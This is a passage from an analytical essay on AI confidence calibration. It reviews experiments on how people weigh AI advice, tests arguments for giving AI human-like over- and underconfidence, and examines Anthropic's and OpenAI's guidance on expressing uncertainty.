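Even with low overlap, people and AI therefore do better together than apart only if the user can compare the two confidences. Sun and colleagues' participants had an average confidence of about 67% before advice, while the models rarely went below 80%. At face value, the models were nearly always more confident than the participants, like the judge who says "85%" when unsure. The card game in the work on human-alignment suggests that overlap matters too, since the AI's advice helped less when its confidence was closer to the participant's.

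Repeated use may slowly increase the overlap between people's confidence and the AI's, but the evidence so far covers only average levels. *As Confidence Aligns* measured whether people became as confident as the AI on average, not whether they became confident about the same questions. Only a match on the same questions would make the AI's confidence redundant. Matching the AI's average confidence can still do harm, by leaving people more confident but no more accurate.

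### The human pattern remains untested

None of these experiments compared the same AI advice with and without a human-like hard-easy effect. Li and colleagues raised or lowered the AI's confidence on all questions. Li and Steyvers did the same and added a reversed version. Fregosi and colleagues set confidence according to whether each answer was right, regardless of the puzzle's difficulty. The models in Sun and colleagues' experiment came closest, because their overconfidence grew as their accuracy fell. But they were overconfident even on answers given as certain, and showed none of the underconfidence that people show on easy questions. The experiment also had no group that saw the same answers with better-calibrated confidence.

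Results for uniform shifts in confidence may not carry over to human-like miscalibration. If an AI's confidence is always 10 points too high, a user can correct it by subtracting 10 points. If the AI shows a hard-easy effect, she has to subtract on hard questions and add on easy ones, which requires recognising which are which. The participants who learned well from feedback needed only a single cut-off for all questions.

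A simple, direct test would give two groups of users advice from an AI that is right on 60% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones. One group would see confidences of 60% and 90%, and the other would see 70% and 80%. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75% in each group, so the groups would differ only in how much the AI's stated confidence changed with difficulty. If people take the numbers at face value, the second group should accept more wrong advice on hard questions and reject more right advice on easy ones. If they can judge the difficulty for themselves, the two groups might do equally well.

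## Arguments for copying human confidence, premise by premise

A developer might still give an AI human-like confidence on purpose. Users might find human-like confidence easier to understand, it might suit ordinary life better than it suits tests, or the AI's job might be to imitate a person.

### Familiarity

1. People understand an adviser's confidence best when the adviser expresses it as a person would.
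2. People make better use of advice when they understand how confident the adviser is.
3. Therefore, an AI adviser should express confidence as a person would.

"As a person would" can mean using the words people use, such as "likely" instead of 73%, or using them whenever people would, including the many times when people are too sure. Suppose that listeners take "likely" to mean about 70%. If 70% of the claims an AI calls "likely" are true, the AI is both easy to understand and well calibrated. If it says "likely" wherever a person would, it might be right only 55% of the time, and listeners would understand the word just as easily but be misled. The argument therefore supports using human vocabulary but not reproducing human errors. Even the vocabulary can be too imprecise, because a doctor who should treat only when the chance of benefit is above 80% can't tell from "likely" whether to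 go ahead.

A defender could reply that listeners already allow for human overconfidence. If they have learned that people who claim 90% are right only about 75% of the time, a calibrated AI that says 90% will get less trust than it deserves. But the reliance experiments show little sign that people adjust for overconfidence in this way. Most people who used Li and colleagues' overconfident AI thought it was well calibrated, and Sun and colleagues' participants became much more confident after seeing a model's high confidence.

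People may also interpret the same behaviour differently when it comes from a machine. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched an agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. In the basic task, the agent picked which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants thought they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot or computer algorithm in others, but the researchers generated both agents' behaviour in the same way.

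| Task | Perceived confidence of the "AI" | Perceived confidence of the "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, human-like behaviour (113 people) | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern, machine-like behaviour (109 people) | 64 | 52 |
| Faint pattern, "computer algorithm" instead of "robot" (56 people) | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has the larger or smaller population (59 people) | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion a face shows (60 people) | 70 | 70 |

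The agents never stated their confidence, so the ratings show what people assume when an AI only gives an answer. On every task except reading emotions, people assumed the AI was more confident than a person who behaved the same way.

Colombatto and Fleming attribute this partly to beliefs about accuracy. In another experiment, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. When the two later performed equally well, people still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident, by about 4 points. That is less than half the gap between robot and person in the first two experiments. Either people expect machines to be far more accurate than people at this task, or something besides expected accuracy also matters.

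Difficulty affected ratings of confidence less when people thought they were watching a robot. In the first experiment, making the pattern one step easier to see raised perceived confidence by 0.78 points for the person and 0.43 for the robot. Users may therefore assume that an AI is nearly as sure on hard questions as on easy ones, unless it tells them otherwise. An AI that copied the human hard-easy effect would only partly correct this assumption, because people's confidence changes too little with difficulty.

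It is less clear whether the illusion makes people follow AI advice. Colombatto and Fleming report that 52 people changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than from a person, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The averages from their statistical model imply that people changed their answers in 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with the person, yet the overall rate was only 30%. The averages would fit better if they described how often people kept their first answer, which would mean that people followed the algorithm less often than the person.

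Other research suggests that the effect of an AI label depends on the situation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even against their own interest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes the opposite error in lie detection. So an AI that used a person's exact words might seem more or less sure than that person.

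Familiarity could also mean that the AI's confidence resembles the particular user's. As the example of the two judges showed, sharing a confidence scale can help, but being sure about the same questions doesn't. Sharing a scale only requires that "80%" mean the same thing whether the AI or the user says it, which it does if both are calibrated.

### Ecological tuning

1. People's confidence is well calibrated on questions that fairly represent the environment in which they learned.
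2. An AI answers questions from the same environment.
3. Therefore, an AI that copies people's confidence will be well calibrated.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the first premise. It is fairly good for factual questions with two possible answers but much weaker for estimates given as ranges and for unfamiliar subjects. Even if the first two premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the AI is also right about as often as people are at each level of confidence.

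Suppose an AI answers 600 questions about which of two German cities is larger. People who use the football cue are 91% confident, but the AI has learned the population figures and is right 99% of the time. It also answers 100 questions about people's own neighbourhoods, such as which of two local shops closes earlier. Residents are 98% confident, but the AI has to guess and is right half the time. If it copies people's confidence, the results are as follows.

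| | Confidence copied from people | AI's accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 city questions | 91% | 99% | −0.08 |
| 100 local questions | 98% | 50% | 0.48 |
| All 700 questions | 92% | 92% | 0 |

The AI is most confident in its guesses, so its AUC is only 0.09. It still looks perfectly calibrated overall, and its expected calibration error would also be 0 with ten equal-width groups, because 91% and 98% fall into the same group.

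Real differences between people and models are probably less extreme, but Cash and colleagues found, using trivia questions, that the two can be overconfident about different things.

Human confidence also depends on a person's own history. *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* describes two experiments, with 50 adults each, in which researchers changed what people believed about their performance during training. This changed their confidence in a later test but not their accuracy. A pupil who has often heard that she is bad at geography may hesitate over answers she gets right. An AI that copied her hesitation would be basing its confidence on feedback about her work rather than its own.

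The second premise is doubtful too, because people choose what to ask. Even if the questions someone encounters are representative, he sends an AI a selected sample of them if he asks only when he is unsure. An AI that copied his confidence would sound unsure every time, however good its answers were.

A better version of the argument would apply the principle of ecological tuning without copying human confidence levels. If people become well calibrated by learning how reliable their cues are, an AI could learn how reliable its own cues are from the questions it receives. It might even develop some human biases this way. RIKEN's *Artificial intelligence shares our confidence bias* (2023) describes an AI model that judged noisy images of numbers and showed the same kind of inflated confidence as people, possibly because of subtle cues in what they see. If those cues are the source, a system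 could acquire the bias by learning from images, without copying human confidence. Developers who can check outcomes could then keep the bias where it improves a proper score and remove it where it doesn't.

This reply doesn't help where outcomes are scarce or nobody can establish them. Human confidence may then be the best information available, as with some of the soft labels discussed earlier. That justifies using it as evidence until there are enough outcomes to check it against, but not preserving its errors afterwards.

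### Simulation

1. A model that stands in for people should behave as they do, including when they are wrong.
2. Being too sure or not sure enough is part of how people behave.
3. Therefore, a model that stands in for people should reproduce their miscalibration.

This argument is sound for the uses it describes. A trainee teacher practising on a simulated student needs one who defends wrong answers as firmly as real students do. A researcher testing a survey on simulated respondents needs to know how sure real ones would claim to be. In both cases the simulation should match people, so a measure such as Pavlovic and colleagues' divergence from human labels is suitable, even though it is a poor test of ordinary calibration.

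Whether existing models can do this is a separate question. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model intended to predict human behaviour across many psychological experiments, made by further training Llama 3.1 70B on data from such experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the model's results on a two-step decision task. People first choose between two options, each of which usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. They then choose again and may win a reward. Suppose a person's first choice leads to the less likely place and they win. If they are thinking ahead, they will switch to the other first option next time, because it reaches that place more often, but if they merely repeat what worked, they will choose the same option again.

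Some people plan ahead, some repeat what worked and some do a mixture. When Centaur played the game, it showed a similar spread of strategies, including the less successful ones. When it predicted people's responses, its average logarithmic penalty was 0.51, the same as if it had given every actual response a probability of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options at each step. People's choices are partly unpredictable, so the modest improvement isn't necessarily a failing.

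These results concern choices, not confidence. Two people can choose the same option when one is 55% sure and the other 95% sure, so matching people's choices doesn't show that a model matches their confidence. Matching the spread of strategies in a group also doesn't show that a model can predict what an individual will do. Matching the group may be enough for a simulated survey, but not for a tutor who needs to know what one student believes.

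A simulated student also has to make a student's mistakes. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Centaur's extra training left the mathematical ability of Llama 3.1 70B intact. That helps in most applications, but a simulated 12-year-old with that ability might state a child's confidence while still getting the sums right, much like the models that Xu and colleagues told to answer as laymen.

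A simulation that predicted the results of past experiments well may not predict new ones. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes treating prediction as explanation in cognitive science. A developer who only wants predictions can do without an explanation as long as the conditions stay the same. But people's calibration changes with the response format, so a simulation that matches their confidence ratings for single answers could still fail when a researcher asks for ranges that are 90% likely to contain the answer. Repeating Hansson and colleagues' experiment on ranges with the simulation would be a good test.

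### Keeping the student's confidence apart from the tutor's

An AI tutor might ask a pupil whether 0.35 or 0.4 is larger. Some pupils choose 0.35 because 35 is larger than 4. The tutor needs three different probabilities, each with its own test.

| Quantity | Tutor's estimate | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this pupil chooses 0.35 | 80% | How often such pupils choose it |
| Confidence the pupil will state after choosing 0.35 | 90% | What those pupils state |
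| Tutor's own probability that 0.35 is larger | 0% | The right answer |

The tutor can be perfectly calibrated about an overconfident pupil. If it gives each of 100 pupils an 80% chance of making this mistake and 80 of them make it, its predictions were well calibrated. The tutor can therefore reproduce human miscalibration in a simulation and still have accurate confidence in its own statements. It could tell a teacher, "She will probably choose 0.35 and be very sure of it, but 0.4 is larger."

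The two jobs conflict only if a developer trains one output to do both. Suppose half of the training examples for this question use the pupils' 90% as the target and the other half use the true value of 0%, with no label to distinguish them. The best single answer under either the Brier score or cross-entropy is then the average, 45%, which is wrong for both purposes. The training data and the instructions must therefore specify whose confidence the model should give.

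Labels may not fully prevent the simulated confidence from affecting the model's own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that training a model to show even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. If so, training a general assistant to imitate overconfident students could make it more confident in its own answers. A developer could test for this by measuring the assistant's own calibration before and after training, or avoid the risk by using a separate model for the simulation.

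Askell and colleagues also distinguish sincere assertions, which present a claim as true in the speaker's own voice, from performative ones, which both speakers know don't directly express the speaker's views. On this distinction, an AI simulating a student who is "90% sure" of a wrong answer isn't lying to a teacher who asked for the simulation. But if the teacher pastes the answer into a worksheet without saying where it came from, the pupils can't know that the 90% was simulated. The number therefore has to be labelled as simulated wherever it appears.

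### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim for

Askell and colleagues set two requirements for Claude's own assertions. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and it should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that honestly reports its confidence meets the second requirement but can still fail the first, because that confidence may be miscalibrated. Copying human confidence could violate both, since the model would state a number that reflected neither the evidence nor its own uncertainty.

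OpenAI's guidance has been closer to the acceptable part of the familiarity argument. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to express uncertainty in everyday language such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. They were also to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. A 70% chance of being right matters to a doctor who needs 80% confidence before acting, but hardly to someone choosing a film.

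OpenAI has since changed the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section, added in August, called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the October 29, 2026 revision reorganised the guidance around five values, one of them honesty and transparency, and dropped most of the detailed style guidance, so the preference for everyday words may no longer apply.

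Both companies' documents describe aims that their models may not meet. Askell and colleagues say so about Claude. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and present tests of how well the company's models follow it.

An aim can also be too loose to produce calibrated confidence. The 2025 Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. The table shows two scoring schemes that are both consistent with this ranking.

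| Outcome | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 | −1 |

If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer earns 2p − 1 points on average under either scheme. A hedged answer earns 1.3p − 0.5 under A and 1.4p − 0.9 under B. Under A, a model does best to answer confidently when p is above 71%, hedge when p is between 38% and 71%, and give no answer when p is lower. Under B, it should answer confidently whenever p is above 50% and never hedge. OpenAI clearly didn't intend the result under B, since it told its models to express uncertainty, but a developer who trained a model on Scheme B would be rewarding the same overconfidence that people show on hard questions.
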